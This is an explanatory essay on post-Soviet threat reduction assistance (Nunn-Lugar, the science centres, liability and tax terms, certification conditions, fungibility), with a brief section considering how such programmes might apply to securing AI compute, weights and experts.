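# Foreign assistance for securing dangerous technologies and retaining their experts after conflict, and its possible use for AI

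## What these programmes do and where they began

Threat reduction assistance is money, equipment or expertise that one state gives another, with its consent, to destroy, secure or redirect dangerous technology. The state that pays is the donor, and the state that has the weapons, materials or experts is the recipient. The modern practice dates from the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991, which left nuclear weapons in four new states: Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. In the first and largest case, the donor was the United States and the recipients were successor states of the Soviet Union, which the United States had spent four decades preparing to fight.

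Christoff (2003), in *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, testimony from the General Accounting Office (GAO, the audit office of the US Congress), reported that Russia inherited about 30,000 nuclear weapons, 40,000 metric tons of declared chemical weapons, some 40 institutes for biological weapons, and 600 metric tons of nuclear material usable in a bomb. That material is plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU), which is uranium with at least 20 per cent of the isotope uranium-235; weapons usually use a much higher share. Soviet security had depended on lavish military spending and autocratic rule, and Russia lost both at roughly the same time. Sometimes the danger came from a facility's own staff. In December 1998, the Russian security service announced that it had stopped employees of a nuclear facility in the Chelyabinsk region from diverting 18.5 kilograms of radioactive material that might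 be usable in weapons, according to Parrish and Robinson's *Efforts to Strengthen Export Controls and Combat Illicit Trafficking and Brain Drain* (2000).

The collapse also left between 30,000 and 75,000 senior weapons scientists without full-time work, according to GAO, along with thousands of junior ones. The wide range suggests that nobody had a list of them. A committee of the US National Research Council visited several institutes and described their finances in *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996). Many were operating on 25 to 50 per cent of their 1980 budgets. A mid-level researcher earned about $100 a month and was not always paid. Arzamas-16, one of the main nuclear weapons laboratories, reported that its state funding had fallen to roughly a quarter of its pre-1991 level. A new contract or grant rarely raised anyone's salary, because the institute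 used it to cover wages it already owed.

### The four tasks

Donors have paid for four kinds of work. The first is destroying weapons. The US Defense Department, for example, helped Russia drain the fuel from surplus missiles, transport them and dismantle them. The second is securing what the recipient keeps, with fences, sensors, cameras, access controls and proper records of the nuclear material in each building. The third is removing material that is hard to protect where it is, as the US Energy Department has done at civilian sites in many countries since 2004. The fourth is redirecting experts who worked on weapons into civilian work. Donors also pay for radiation detectors at borders and training for export control officials, to catch what the other four miss.

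Redirection differs from retention, which means keeping experts in their country and profession, whatever they work on. A physicist who takes a civilian grant and stays at his weapons laboratory counts as retained, but whether he counts as redirected depends on how much weapons work he still does.

Unlike forced disarmament, these programmes require the host country's consent. The Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2015) states that they cannot operate without it. The study also describes them as part of a toolkit that includes diplomacy, sanctions and the threat of military intervention. Sanctions and threats put pressure on a country to give up a weapon, whereas assistance makes it easier for the country to give the weapon up or guard it.

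The founding statute, the U.S. Congress' *The CFE Treaty Implementation Act* (1991), separated this assistance from ordinary aid. Congress put weapons destruction in one title, with up to $400 million, and emergency food and medical supplies in another, with up to $100 million. Both sums came from the defence budget, but Congress justified the weapons money by the danger of theft, sale and proliferation, and the food by the risk that hardship would bring antidemocratic forces back to power. Science funding was divided in a similar way. The International Science Foundation, set up in 1992, made more than 25,000 emergency grants of $500 to scientists across the former Soviet Union to keep basic research alive, while other programmes targeted people who had worked on weapons of mass destruction.

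A state can also hire a defeated enemy's specialists, as the United States hired German rocket engineers after 1945, which transfers their skills to the victor. A donor that instead pays experts to stay in their own country has to trust that they won't use their skills to do harm there.

### From the Nunn-Lugar Act to a worldwide effort

In August 1991 a failed coup in Moscow raised the question of who controlled the Soviet arsenal. President Gorbachev asked for Western help in dismantling nuclear weapons, and Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar attached an amendment to a bill on conventional forces in Europe. The amendment became law on 12 December 1991 as the *Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act of 1991*, better known as the Nunn-Lugar Act, and the resulting programme was called Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR). Congress named three dangers in the Act: that the weapons would be divided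 among the successor states in a way that endangered safety or stability; that they would be seized, stolen, sold or used; and that weapons, components or know-how would be transferred abroad. The Act authorised help with destroying, transporting, storing and safeguarding weapons, on conditions that included the recipient spending its own money.

The original law thus listed know-how among the dangers but did not include payments to scientists among the tasks. Congress filled this gap with a further law in October 1992. One of its stated purposes, now in the U.S. Code, was research work that would "offer scientists and engineers alternatives to emigration". The same clause mentions preventing the spread of weapons technology and the break-up of the successor states' technological base, so redirection and retention entered American law together.

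Germany proposed an international fund for weapons scientists in 1991. In Moscow in November 1992, the United States, Russia, Japan and the European Community signed an agreement to create the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), an intergovernmental body that pays former weapons scientists for civilian research. Members of the Russian parliament suspected that the agreement would permit spying, and ratification was still pending when President Yeltsin dissolved the parliament in October 1993. The four parties then signed a protocol that brought the agreement into force provisionally, and the National Research Council dates the centre's official establishment to 2 March 1994. A sister body for Ukraine, the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine (STCU), followed in Kyiv in 1995. From here on, "science centre" means either body.

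The US Energy Department's involvement began with its laboratories. Scientists from Los Alamos and Arzamas-16 began joint work on basic physics almost as soon as the Soviet Union dissolved, and this led to work on controlling nuclear material. In 1994 the department started a programme to engage weapons scientists in projects with commercial potential, later called Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention. In 1995 it launched the Material Protection, Control, and Accounting Program, which installed security systems at nuclear sites. It later added the Nuclear Cities Initiative, which sought commercial work for unemployed weapons scientists.

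Other governments made their largest pledge after the attacks of 11 September 2001. At Kananaskis in Canada, the G8 (2002) launched a Global Partnership and promised to raise up to $20 billion over ten years, to be spent first in Russia. The leaders listed four priorities: destroying chemical weapons, dismantling retired nuclear submarines, disposing of fissile material and employing former weapons scientists.

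Extending this assistance beyond the former Soviet Union took longer, largely because of opposition in the US House of Representatives. The Senate voted in 2002 to let the Defense Department spend up to $50 million of CTR money elsewhere, but Congress did not agree until the following year, and then only for short-term projects. The Bush administration first used this authority in 2004, to eliminate chemical weapons in Albania. The same broad category of assistance included work with scientists in Iraq and Libya and the destruction of Syria's chemical weapons. By 2013 the Defense Department was funding roughly as much work outside the former Soviet Union as inside it, according to the Congressional Research Service. In late 2014 Russia told Washington that it would accept no more help in securing its weapons-grade uranium and plutonium.

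"After conflict" means something different in nearly every one of these places. The Cold War ended without a battle between the two sides, and Russia negotiated as an undefeated nuclear power. Iraq's government fell to an invasion in 2003. Libya began disarming in 2004 while Muammar Qaddafi was still in full control, and a new government resumed the work after the 2011 war that overthrew him. Syria gave up its declared chemical weapons in the middle of a civil war. Albania fits the phrase least well, because its stock was left over from communist rule and no war had brought the donors in. In each case, an upheaval changed who controlled dangerous things, or what their owners wanted to do with them.

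### Why people matter as well as material

The case for paying weapons scientists depends on their having knowledge that donors cannot secure by guarding materials and blueprints. The sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, whose definition appears in Physics Today's *Learning to Build the Bomb*, call knowledge explicit when people can put it into words or symbols and pass it on in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is skill learned by practice that documents do not fully convey. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they conclude that if designing stopped and no new generation learned the craft, nuclear weapons would in an important though qualified sense be uninvented, and anyone who wanted them back would have to repeat much of the inventing.

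Historical cases suggest that written knowledge is not enough to build a bomb quickly, though some of them also have other explanations. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013), an article in a CIA journal, cites the laboratory that the United States opened at Livermore in 1952. Its designers had all the written knowledge of Los Alamos, but their first two tests fizzled, and one blast failed to knock down the tower that held the device. The Livermore group had also insisted on novel designs and materials, so missing skill explains only part of the failure. The Soviet Union had documents from the spy Klaus Fuchs and still needed four years to copy the American bomb, but much of that time went into building a nuclear industry, so the delay reflects the need for factories as much as the need for skill. Pakistan is perhaps the better example. If press reports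 are right, China gave it a bomb blueprint and enough highly enriched uranium (HEU) for two weapons in 1982, yet this barely sped up its programme.

Dennis also writes that the American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable weapons designer, and that even at the height of the Cold War they had only about 50 designers of that standard. That is far fewer than GAO's 30,000 to 75,000, which raises the question of whether donors should spread their money thinly or concentrate it on the designers. But building a working weapon also requires machinists and assemblers, who have tacit knowledge of their own.

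Biological weapons seem to depend even more on how people work together. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former production plant in Kazakhstan, concludes that money, recipes, equipment and infrastructure are not enough to make a usable weapon without the staff's accumulated experience. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), Ouagrham-Gormley adds that management and the organisation of work also matter, and finds that secrecy hinders covert programmes because their staff cannot share what they know. Donors therefore have reason to worry about experienced staff, although a single émigré takes only part of the team's ability.

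A well-known counterexample is the Nth Country Experiment, which the Livermore laboratory ran in the 1960s and Nautilus describes in *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. The laboratory gave three young physicists with no weapons background access only to unclassified sources and asked them for a credible bomb design, which they produced. A design on paper is some distance from a working device, but the experiment shows that ignorance alone will not protect anyone for long. Tacit knowledge also loses its value as manufacturers build it into machines. The polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, once required a technician with "golden hands" but can now be done with a machine and a short training course. Dennis himself claims only that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower, costlier and more prone to early failure. On this evidence, keeping experts out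 of foreign weapons programmes delays those programmes, and the length of the delay depends on what else they already have.

In the early 1990s, most people who worried about the spread of Soviet weapons expertise feared that bomb designers would emigrate to countries such as Iran or North Korea. Jonathan Tucker's *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 1999, reported that the predicted mass exodus had not happened. About 300 former scientists of Biopreparat, the nominally civilian arm of the Soviet biological weapons programme, had left for the United States, Europe and elsewhere, and nobody knew how many had gone to countries of concern. Press reports described Iranian offers of up to $5,000 a month. Most scientists refused, though Russian colleagues said that at least five had accepted. Tucker's main explanation was that few Russians wanted to leave their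 family and friends. That complicates any claim that grants kept them at home, since the effect of the grants has to be judged against what would have happened without them.

Scientists can pass on their expertise without emigrating. Some reportedly took one-year contracts in Iran, and one institute director led a delegation to Tehran in 1998 that, according to a Moscow newspaper, passed on information about using plant diseases against crops. Foreign agents approached others inside Russia, often under cover of ordinary business. Tucker also feared that scientists would sell documents on production methods or advise foreign projects by e-mail or fax alongside their legitimate jobs, which he called "moonlighting by modem". By 2000 Parrish and Robinson saw the problem shifting towards the training of foreigners. In July 1998 the Russian government had closed a course for Iranian students at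 a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds. A grant that gives a scientist a reason to stay home does little by itself to close any of these routes, because someone would also have to know how he spends his time.

Short visits may matter most where the buyer lacks one specific skill. Vyacheslav Danilenko, a former Soviet weapons scientist, apparently taught Iranian engineers to make fast-acting detonators, according to Dennis. Dennis relies on a 2011 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency and the commentary that followed it. The American programmes for weapons scientists seem to have missed Danilenko.

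### Rivals and states that are losing control

Donors need different approaches for a rival state that still functions and for a state that is losing control. A functioning rival guards its own weapons and pays its own scientists. The donor worries about what that government might decide to do, while the government is wary of what the donor's inspectors might learn. When a state is losing control, the donor worries that weapons will be stolen or sold, or that scientists will leave, against the government's wishes. The government then largely shares the donor's aims but may be unable to achieve them, and in a civil war it may be unclear who can consent to the assistance.

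Russia in the 1990s could not pay its guards, yet it kept Americans out of its warhead storage sites on grounds of national security, which makes its record hard to interpret. Assistance went furthest where the US and Russian governments already shared a goal. Christoff attributes the progress in destroying missiles, bombers and submarines to targets that both sides had accepted in the START arms treaty, and to relatively open access. By 2012 Russia could finance much of the work itself and had less reason to tolerate foreign contractors at military sites.

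For Syria, at the other extreme, American officials planned for the government losing control of its chemical weapons and concluded that securing them would probably take ground troops. So the United States helped neighbouring states strengthen their borders instead. Threat reduction proper could begin only when the Syrian government agreed in September 2013 to give up its chemical weapons, and the United States then did most of its destruction work outside the country.

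### What an AI capability consists of

An advanced AI capability also combines hardware, information and skill, though in different proportions from a weapon. Compute is the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models, and it is bulky, expensive and countable. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves. They fit in a file, so a thief can copy the model without depriving the owner of it. Methods are the algorithms, training procedures and ways of preparing data. Some are published, some are written down but secret, and some are tacit in the sense above. People are the researchers and engineers who choose the methods and work out why a training run failed. A donor could help to guard a data centre much as it guards a store of plutonium. The removal of weights is hard to verify, because an inspector who watches someone delete a file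 cannot tell whether another copy exists.

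## How the agreements were written: money, access and conditions

American assistance to the former Soviet states was governed by a US statute and by an agreement with each recipient government. The statute specified where the money came from and what the President had to certify before spending it. Each agreement set out who would pay for an accident, whether the recipient could tax the work, and what American inspectors could see. The science centre in Moscow had its own treaty and rulebook. The governments involved had little reason to trust each other, and many of the clauses are easiest to understand as answers to a particular suspicion, such as that Russia would put the money into new missiles or that the inspectors had come to spy.

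### Defence money and its rivals

Title II of the U.S. *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act of 1991*, known as the Nunn-Lugar Act, provided no new money. The President could only transfer the $400 million from funds the Defense Department already held for 1992. He could not take it from anything the Secretary of Defense judged essential to military readiness, such as training, and the White House budget director had to confirm that the spending would count as defence under the legal budget caps. At least 15 days before committing any funds, the President also had to tell Congress which account the money would come from and what he planned to spend it on.

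The Act also has a repayment clause. It required the President to make the help conditional, to the extent he thought appropriate, on the recipient's agreeing to pay for it in natural resources. Congress had oil for the Strategic Petroleum Reserve in mind. The President could in effect waive the condition by finding it inappropriate, but its inclusion suggests that Congress did not regard the help as a gift.

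Funding the Nunn-Lugar programme from the defence budget probably helped it through the House of Representatives, which had long been unenthusiastic about foreign aid. It also meant that the programme competed with the American armed forces for money. *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* (Woolf, 2002), a study for Congress, reports that analysts thought the first Bush administration would rather have spent the money on American defence. The administration spent less than $30 million in the first year. The authority to spend the money also had a time limit, and by the end of 1994 the government had lost the right to spend $329 million of the first $1.2 billion.

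The choice of budget may also have influenced which tasks got money. Some of the analysts Woolf cites thought the Defense Department had more say than other agencies because it held the funds, and that it preferred dismantling weapons. By January 2002 the department had committed about $1.58 billion to destruction and dismantlement, $860 million to guarding weapons and materials, and $360 million to what it called demilitarisation, which included grants to scientists.

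In the 1994 budget, Congress allowed the money to be spent on housing for demobilised officers and environmental clean-up at former bases, but two years later it began to forbid both. Members asked why American veterans should go without housing while Russian officers received it. William Perry, the Secretary of Defense, answered that several of the new states had laws against disbanding a military unit until its retiring officers had civilian homes. A donor that refused to fund housing might therefore pay to scrap missiles that the recipient could not legally retire.

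### Six commitments

Before a state could receive help with destroying weapons, the President had to certify to Congress that it was committed to:

1. investing substantially from its own resources in dismantling or destroying the weapons;
2. forgoing military modernisation beyond its legitimate defence needs, and not replacing the weapons of mass destruction that it destroyed;
3. keeping fissionable material and other parts of destroyed nuclear weapons out of new ones;
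4. making it easier for the United States to verify the destruction that the programme supported;
5. complying with all relevant arms control agreements;
6. observing internationally recognised human rights, including the protection of minorities.

The President had to certify only that a state was "committed" to doing these things, not that it had done them, and a government can commit itself to something merely by announcing it.

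The Clinton administration certified Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan every year through fiscal year 1997. Some of its reasoning, as Woolf describes it, was thin. The administration acknowledged open questions about Russia's compliance with the treaty banning biological weapons and with two chemical weapons agreements, but certified Russia anyway, citing its record under other treaties and President Yeltsin's assurances that he would resolve those questions. On human rights, it pointed to political reform, although Russia had been fighting a war in Chechnya. On the reuse of nuclear material, it cited Russia's agreement to sell the United States 500 metric tons of uranium from weapons, although American officials could not see what Russia did with the rest of its stock.

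The administration had a better case on modernisation. Critics in Congress took the second commitment to be empty because Russia was building a new intercontinental missile, the SS-27, while the United States helped it scrap old ones. But the SS-27 carried a single warhead, and American negotiators had spent years trying to move Russia from missiles with many warheads to missiles with one, because those with many are more tempting to use in a first strike.

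The US administration withdrew its certification of Belarus for fiscal year 1998 because of a pattern of human rights abuses. By then Belarus had sent the nuclear weapons on its territory back to Russia. Its share of the programme was about $70 million, compared with $2.3 billion for Russia, and the United States had spent nearly all of it by January 2002. This is only one case, but it is consistent with the suspicion that a donor enforces broad conditions when it has little to lose by doing so.

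Critics proposed deleting the words "committed to", so that the President would have to certify actual compliance. Supporters of the programme replied that the two sides nearly always had questions about each other's compliance, most of them minor. They also pointed out that strict conditions could be self-defeating. Russia needed a destruction plant to meet its chemical weapons obligations, so requiring it to comply before it received help with the plant would have left the weapons where they were. And if Washington forced Russia to choose between building new missiles and receiving American help to scrap old ones, Russia would probably keep building missiles without scrapping the old ones.

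Congress compromised by blocking 1999 spending on chemical and biological weapons projects until the administration certified real compliance with the relevant agreements. The administration could in effect waive this condition by certifying instead that the projects were in the U.S. national security interest. The commitment to invest one's own resources also became narrower. In the version printed in Justia's *2004 US Code* (2004), it applies only to a state required by a treaty or other agreement to destroy its weapons.

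Congress had more success with conditions on single projects. At Mayak in the Urals, where the United States was helping Russia build a store for plutonium from dismantled warheads, Congress withheld the 1998 funds until the two governments had agreed on the total American cost and on a way to monitor what went into the building. In 2000 and 2001 it refused to pay for building the chemical weapons destruction plant. For 2002 it approved $35 million for construction, when Russia was contributing its own money and other countries seemed willing to help. Officials could check whether a cost-sharing agreement had been signed, whereas the condition that a state be "committed" to human rights depended on the President's judgment.

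### Who pays for an accident

The statute bound only the American side, so the United States also needed Russia's agreement to work there. Russia signed when Presidents Bush and Yeltsin met in Washington on 17 June 1992. The *United States and Russian Agreement on the SSD Program* (1992), in which SSD stands for "safe, secure dismantlement", was the first of the "umbrella agreements", which set the legal terms for all later projects in a country. Its initial term was seven years, and either government could leave on 90 days' notice. It overrode any project agreement that contradicted it. It was extended twice and lapsed in 2013.

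The liability clause caused the most trouble. Russia promised not to sue the United States, its staff or its contractors for damage to Russian property or for the death or injury of Russian personnel, except over breaches of contract. Russia also took responsibility for claims by anyone else over what Americans or their contractors did in the course of their duties. The clause makes no exception for negligence. A project agreement on chemical weapons adds that the United States is not responsible for the proper use or the failure of anything it supplies.

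Brubaker and Spector (2003), in *Liability and Western Nonproliferation Assistance to Russia*, explain why donors insisted on this. They imagine an accident at a Russian power reactor that does $50 million of damage in the United States. If the United States had not helped with the reactor's safety, it would lose only that $50 million, but if helping had made it liable for all the damage everywhere, it could owe many billions. If the total were $10 billion, a figure used here only for illustration, the help would have to make the accident more than 200 times less likely to reduce the United States' expected loss. Hardly any safety upgrade could be relied on to do that, so a donor with open-ended liability would be better off financially if it didn't help.

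Donors also argued that Russia would have been liable for its own accidents anyway, and that their help reduced this risk by making accidents rarer.

The Russian objections are also reasonable. Foreign equipment can be defective, and Russian officials couldn't always check it. In 1995 the United States supplied a computer code for nuclear accounting that turned out to have a flaw. A contractor's employee might even cause harm on purpose. The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous conditions were to begin with, although the donors' argument assumes they agreed. Russia long maintained that its reactors were safe and that the Americans exaggerated the weaknesses in its nuclear security. Someone who believes that will see a foreign contractor in a nuclear plant as a new risk.

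Russia accepted the terms in 1992 but resisted them afterwards. In later agreements it usually insisted on keeping its sovereign immunity (a state's protection against lawsuits) and on denying foreign courts jurisdiction over third-party claims. European donors accepted such compromises, but the United States kept demanding the 1992 terms. By 2003 the dispute had put at risk the renewal of the Nuclear Cities Initiative and a plan to dispose of 34 tons of weapons plutonium. Leaders at the G8 summit in Kananaskis agreed on the sentence about liability only after the meeting had begun.

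Neither side's position did much for potential victims. A repeat of the Chernobyl disaster might cost $100 billion, according to an OECD estimate. Russia needed Western help because it could not find sums like that. Brubaker and Spector contrast this with American law on civilian reactors, which requires each operator to buy $300 million of private insurance. After a large accident, all the operators also pay into a common pool, which brings the total available to about $9.5 billion. The agreements with Russia named the party that would pay but set up no fund. Contractors noticed this, and many took only work with little risk of a serious accident, despite Russia's promise to cover them. Both governments would probably have argued less about liability if someone had set aside substantial money to cover it.

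### Taxes and inspections

Under the 1992 agreement, Russia could not tax the American work, charge duty on imported equipment or inspect it at customs. Contractors could also buy goods and services inside Russia free of tax. The United States clearly wanted these exemptions because Russian taxes would have moved American defence money into Russia's general budget, where it could have been spent on anything. Russia gave up revenue at a time when it could not pay its own scientists, and it let foreigners bring uninspected equipment to military sites. Where such exemptions were missing or failed, the loss could be considerable. Woolf cites a 1999 audit of the Energy Department's scheme for finding scientists commercial work, which found that Russian institutes had received only about a third of the money and that taxes and other charges then reduced what reached the scientists.

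The agreement gave the American government the right to examine how Russia used any equipment, training or services it had received, "if possible at sites of their location or use". The Americans could also inspect the related records while the agreement lasted and for three years afterwards. Russia had room to refuse, both because of the words "if possible" and because all inspections had to follow procedures that the two governments still had to agree on.

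The right also covered only what the United States supplied, so it gave American officials no general permission to inspect Russian weapons or their storage sites. Russia repeatedly said it could dismantle its warheads without help, and by declining help it avoided the inspections that would have come with it.

Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy was unwilling to admit Americans to the sensitive sites that held most of the nuclear material. The agreement also made the ministry responsible for carrying out Russia's side of the programme for nuclear weapons, so the Americans had to negotiate access with the body they wanted to inspect. Some Russian officials offered access only if Russians could visit the equivalent American sites. This was a natural request from a state that had not lost a war, but the agreement did not provide for it.

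The provisions also differ in how long they last. Russia's promises on liability, tax and proper use of the equipment continue indefinitely after the agreement ends. The American right to inspect does not, so three years after the agreement's end, the United States would have no right to check whether Russia was still using the equipment properly.

### Equipment instead of cash

Most of the aid money never entered a Russian bank account. The U.S. Congress wrote into the Nunn-Lugar Act that the programme should use American technology and technicians as far as feasible. Once the two governments had agreed on a project, the Defense Department hired American firms to deliver equipment or do the work, and paid them as the work progressed. Early deliveries included bullet-proof Kevlar blankets, secure canisters and better rail cars for moving warheads. Heather Wilson, a critic whom Woolf quotes,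 claimed that the first shopping list came largely from ideas officials had picked up from Russian delegates at cocktail parties.

The United States did not give Russia cash, mainly because it distrusted how the money would be used. Senator Nunn told the Senate that "we are not furnishing cash to the Russians", which meant they could not divert it to other defence programmes. Inspectors could also track equipment, such as rail cars, more easily than money. Spending defence money with American firms presumably helped the programme in Congress too. Opponents still objected because the aid saved Russia money on scrapping old missiles, and a ban on cash could not stop it from spending those savings on new ones.

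The Defense Department delayed the work by using its standard contracting procedures for several years. It had designed these for buying American weapons rather than dismantling Russian ones. After three years, the government had committed $434 million and spent only about a tenth of the $1.2 billion that Congress had provided. The department set up a separate office in early 1994 to speed up the contracts, and spending then rose quickly.

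This method works better for equipment and facilities, such as blankets and missile silos, than for retaining experts. A donor that wants a physicist to stay in his own country and do civilian work has to pay him, so donors created a different kind of institution to do that.

### The science centre's rules

Each of the four parties to the ISTC agreement had one vote on the Governing Board. The European Community and Euratom, its counterpart for atomic energy, counted as one party and shared a vote, according to the Community's regulation in EUR-Lex. The agreement, reprinted by the National Academies, required the board to decide by consensus, so any party, including Russia, could block a project or a budget. Russia also provided the building, maintenance and security, and paid its own nationals on the staff.

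More detailed rules followed in the *Statute of the International Science and Technology Center*, which the board adopted on 17 March 1994 and the National Research Council reprinted in 1996. Suppose physicists at a Russian weapons institute want to develop a way to trace radioactive pollution in rivers. Under the Statute, their project would go through these stages.

The physicists send the centre's Executive Director a proposal that describes the work, the participants, the expected commercial results and the costs, divided into salaries, equipment, materials and travel. The institute may add overheads of up to 10 per cent of the costs, excluding equipment and travel. The proposal must also contain assurances that donors can monitor and audit the work.

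The centre exists for people with weapons skills, but the Statute does not list a declaration of each participant's past work among the minimum contents of a proposal. The Executive Director assesses whether the project fits the centre's objectives, and reviewers look at the participants' qualifications. The centre could require a declaration in its instructions to applicants, but the Statute leaves the most important test of eligibility to the staff and the board.

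**Host approval.** The director asks the government of the country where the work will take place for its consent. If the government has not answered after 30 days, the director tells the board, which still cannot approve the project without that consent. Russia could therefore stop a project in Russia at two points, first as host and then as a member of the board.

**Review and decision.** Within five days of submission, the director sends the proposal to scientific advisers appointed by the parties. Each adviser can consult up to three outside experts and has 30 days to reply. By the forty-fifth day, the director must either pass the proposal to the board or discuss a revision with the physicists. The board normally has at least 45 days to consider the proposal and must take it up by its next meeting after that. Under these deadlines, a proposal that needs no revision should get an answer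 in about three months, plus the wait for a meeting.

**Payment.** The centre signs a contract with the institute that sets a timetable and the conditions for each payment. The Statute lets the centre pay either organisations or individuals, in hard currency or local money. Paying individuals directly was attractive where institutes used new grants to cover wages they already owed. The contract cannot cover profit or taxes of any kind, including the scientists' personal income tax. The United States, Japan and the European Community added a statement that "profit" included contributions to pensions and social insurance. Russia agreed to list those costs on each proposal as its own contribution in kind.

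**Reports and audit.** The institute reports regularly on its results and spending. With 20 days' notice, the centre or a donor that finances the project may inspect the work, including the equipment, records and staff involved. The contract specifies which parts of the site are open to inspection, and the institute may keep inspectors out of the rest.

When the grant ends, the institute returns any unspent money, keeps its records for two more years and can use the laboratory for other work. If the institute has broken the terms, the centre can demand all the payments and equipment back. The final appeal is to the board, on which the institute's own government has a seat.

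If the physicists invent something useful, their institute owns it worldwide, and the named inventors receive at least 15 per cent of its royalties. The donor that paid for the project gets an exclusive, royalty-free licence to use the invention commercially in its own territory. Ownership gives the institute something to sell once the grant ends, which lasting redirection requires. But the licence removes the most natural foreign customer, because firms in the donor's country can obtain the invention without paying the institute. Under the Statute, the two sides may agree on other terms, and are expected to when an invention looks likely to earn far more than the donor put in.

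These access rights are more precise than those in the 1992 agreement between the governments, and they probably caused fewer quarrels because the institute knew in advance which rooms it had to open. But they apply only to the project, not to the scientist's other work. According to the Office of Justice Programs' abstract of a 2001 audit, the contracts did not let auditors track what scientists did with the rest of their time, and some scientists worked on a project for only a few days a year. The State Department regarded the grants as a supplement to a scientist's other income, which would make him less likely to sell his skills abroad. On that view, it was acceptable for him to spend the rest of his time at a weapons institute. The rules therefore suit retention better than redirection, although of the two, the agreement lists only redirection as an objective.

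### Three routes compared

Donors could work through agreements between governments, through the international science centre in Moscow, or through direct cooperation between laboratories such as Los Alamos and Arzamas-16. Direct cooperation was the quickest, because a joint experiment between two institutes requires far less paperwork than an agreement between two governments to move warheads. After the Nunn-Lugar Act, the United States took six months to reach its umbrella agreement with Russia and about two years to reach those with Ukraine and Kazakhstan. The science centre opened more than a year after its agreement was signed.

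Arrangements that moved faster seem to have provided less formal access. The government agreement gave the United States a broad right of inspection, which Russia could narrow in practice. The centre's contracts gave donors a more limited but more precisely defined right. Cooperation between laboratories relied more on what the Russian institute, and the ministry above it, chose to show its partners. That may have been enough for joint physics, but it was a weak basis for controlling money. The 1999 audit found that officials in the Energy Department's commercial scheme, which grew out of such contacts, didn't always know how many scientists they were paying.

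All three routes depended on politics, though at different points. Work under the government agreement needed an annual budget, the President's certification and the cooperation of a Russian ministry, and either side could end it within three months. The centre had several donors, so it could survive a cut by one, but any board member could block a decision and Russia could refuse any project on its soil. The laboratories avoided many of these obstacles while their work was small. As the Energy Department's programmes for weapons scientists grew, Congress took more interest in them, and for 2000 it gave the Nuclear Cities Initiative $7.5 million of the $30 million the administration had requested. The initiative also rested on an agreement between the two governments, which brought back the dispute over liability. The laboratory route looks better suited to starting quickly and building trust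 than to spending large sums.

Comparing the texts of the agreements does not show how any of these routes worked in practice, including whether Russia admitted the inspectors, whether the money reached the scientists, and whether anyone used the negotiated rights. The United States had the right to examine its equipment in Russia from June 1992, but according to Woolf, congressional auditors reported in 1994 that it had not yet carried out any audits.

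## What theory says about paying a rival to secure its technology

The ban on cash and the rights of inspection responded to a more basic doubt about whether a state should help a rival with its weapons at all. In the Senate debate of 1991, Joseph Biden argued that Americans would be "assisting ourselves", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nunn-Lugar at 15*. Malcolm Wallop and other conservatives called the amendment foreign aid to an enemy state, and warned that Moscow would spend its own money on more military hardware. Both men could have been right about the same project, because aid can make a rival both safer and richer.

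### The argument for assistance

The case for assistance rests on five premises:

1. If the recipient loses control of its weapons, materials or experts, the donor will suffer.
2. Without help, the recipient would leave the danger in place, or deal with it later or less carefully.
3. The help reduces the danger.
4. The donor could not buy as much safety by spending the money at home.
5. Side effects, such as a better-funded rival army, do not outweigh the gain.

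Few people in Washington denied that loose Soviet weapons endangered the United States. The Senate passed the Nunn-Lugar Act by 86 votes to 8. Rich Kelly, who attacked the programme for the Cato Institute in *The Nunn-Lugar Act* (1996), wrote that even the firmest opponents of foreign aid had seen the value of an emergency effort.

They disagreed more about whether the money would be better spent at home. William Perry called the programme "defense by other means". Spring (1995), in *The Defense Budget for Defense*, thought that defence money should improve American military capabilities and wanted these funds to go to the B-2 bomber. The Arms Control Association's *Nunn Lugar's Unfinished Agenda* replied to such complaints that seven years of the programme had cost less than $3 billion, less than one year of research on missile defence. That shows the assistance was cheap, but its value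 depends on how much danger it removed.

The premises can be combined in an inequality. Let L be the harm to the donor if control fails, p the yearly chance of failure without help, and p′ the chance with it. C is the yearly cost of the help and H the harm from its side effects. The help is worth giving if:

(p − p′) × L > C + H

Suppose a stolen bomb would do $500 billion of damage to the United States, and the programme costs $400 million a year and has no side effects. The programme pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of the theft by 0.08 of a percentage point, for example from 1 per cent to 0.92 per cent. Nobody can measure such a small change in the chance of something that has never happened, so supporters can always claim that the programme is worth its price, and critics can't use the record of thefts to refute them. This may be why the critics concentrated on the side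 effects and on whether the recipient would have done the work anyway.

### Fungibility

Kelly charged that the aid had eased the Russian military's money troubles, freeing resources for modernisation and the war in Chechnya. Representative Solomon made the same point in the debate on the 1997 budget, saying "if we are giving them this money, it is freeing up other money". Economists call this fungibility, the degree to which aid for one purpose frees the recipient's own money for another.

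Suppose a donor gives aid worth A for a task on which the recipient would otherwise have spent S. The recipient can withdraw its own money only where the aid replaces it, so the most it can free for other uses is the smaller of A and S. If A is 100 and S is 30, the recipient frees 30, and spending on the task rises from 30 to 100. If S is 0, the recipient frees nothing, and spending on the task rises by the full 100. If S is 150, the recipient can free 100 while spending on the task stays at 150, so the donor has in effect paid 100 into the recipient's general budget.

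The harm also depends on where the freed money goes. If the government spread it evenly over a budget in which defence took a fifth, 6 of the 30 would go to the armed forces, but if the defence ministry kept its own savings, it would have all 30. The second case is more worrying. It is perhaps also more likely, because governments normally pay for scrapping missiles out of the military budget.

Giving equipment instead of cash does not answer this objection, because the recipient saves the same amount either way. Supporters argued more convincingly that S was close to zero. Those Woolf cites said Russia would not itself have paid to eliminate its old weapons safely. Officials in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan likewise said they could not eliminate the weapons on their territory unless someone else paid.

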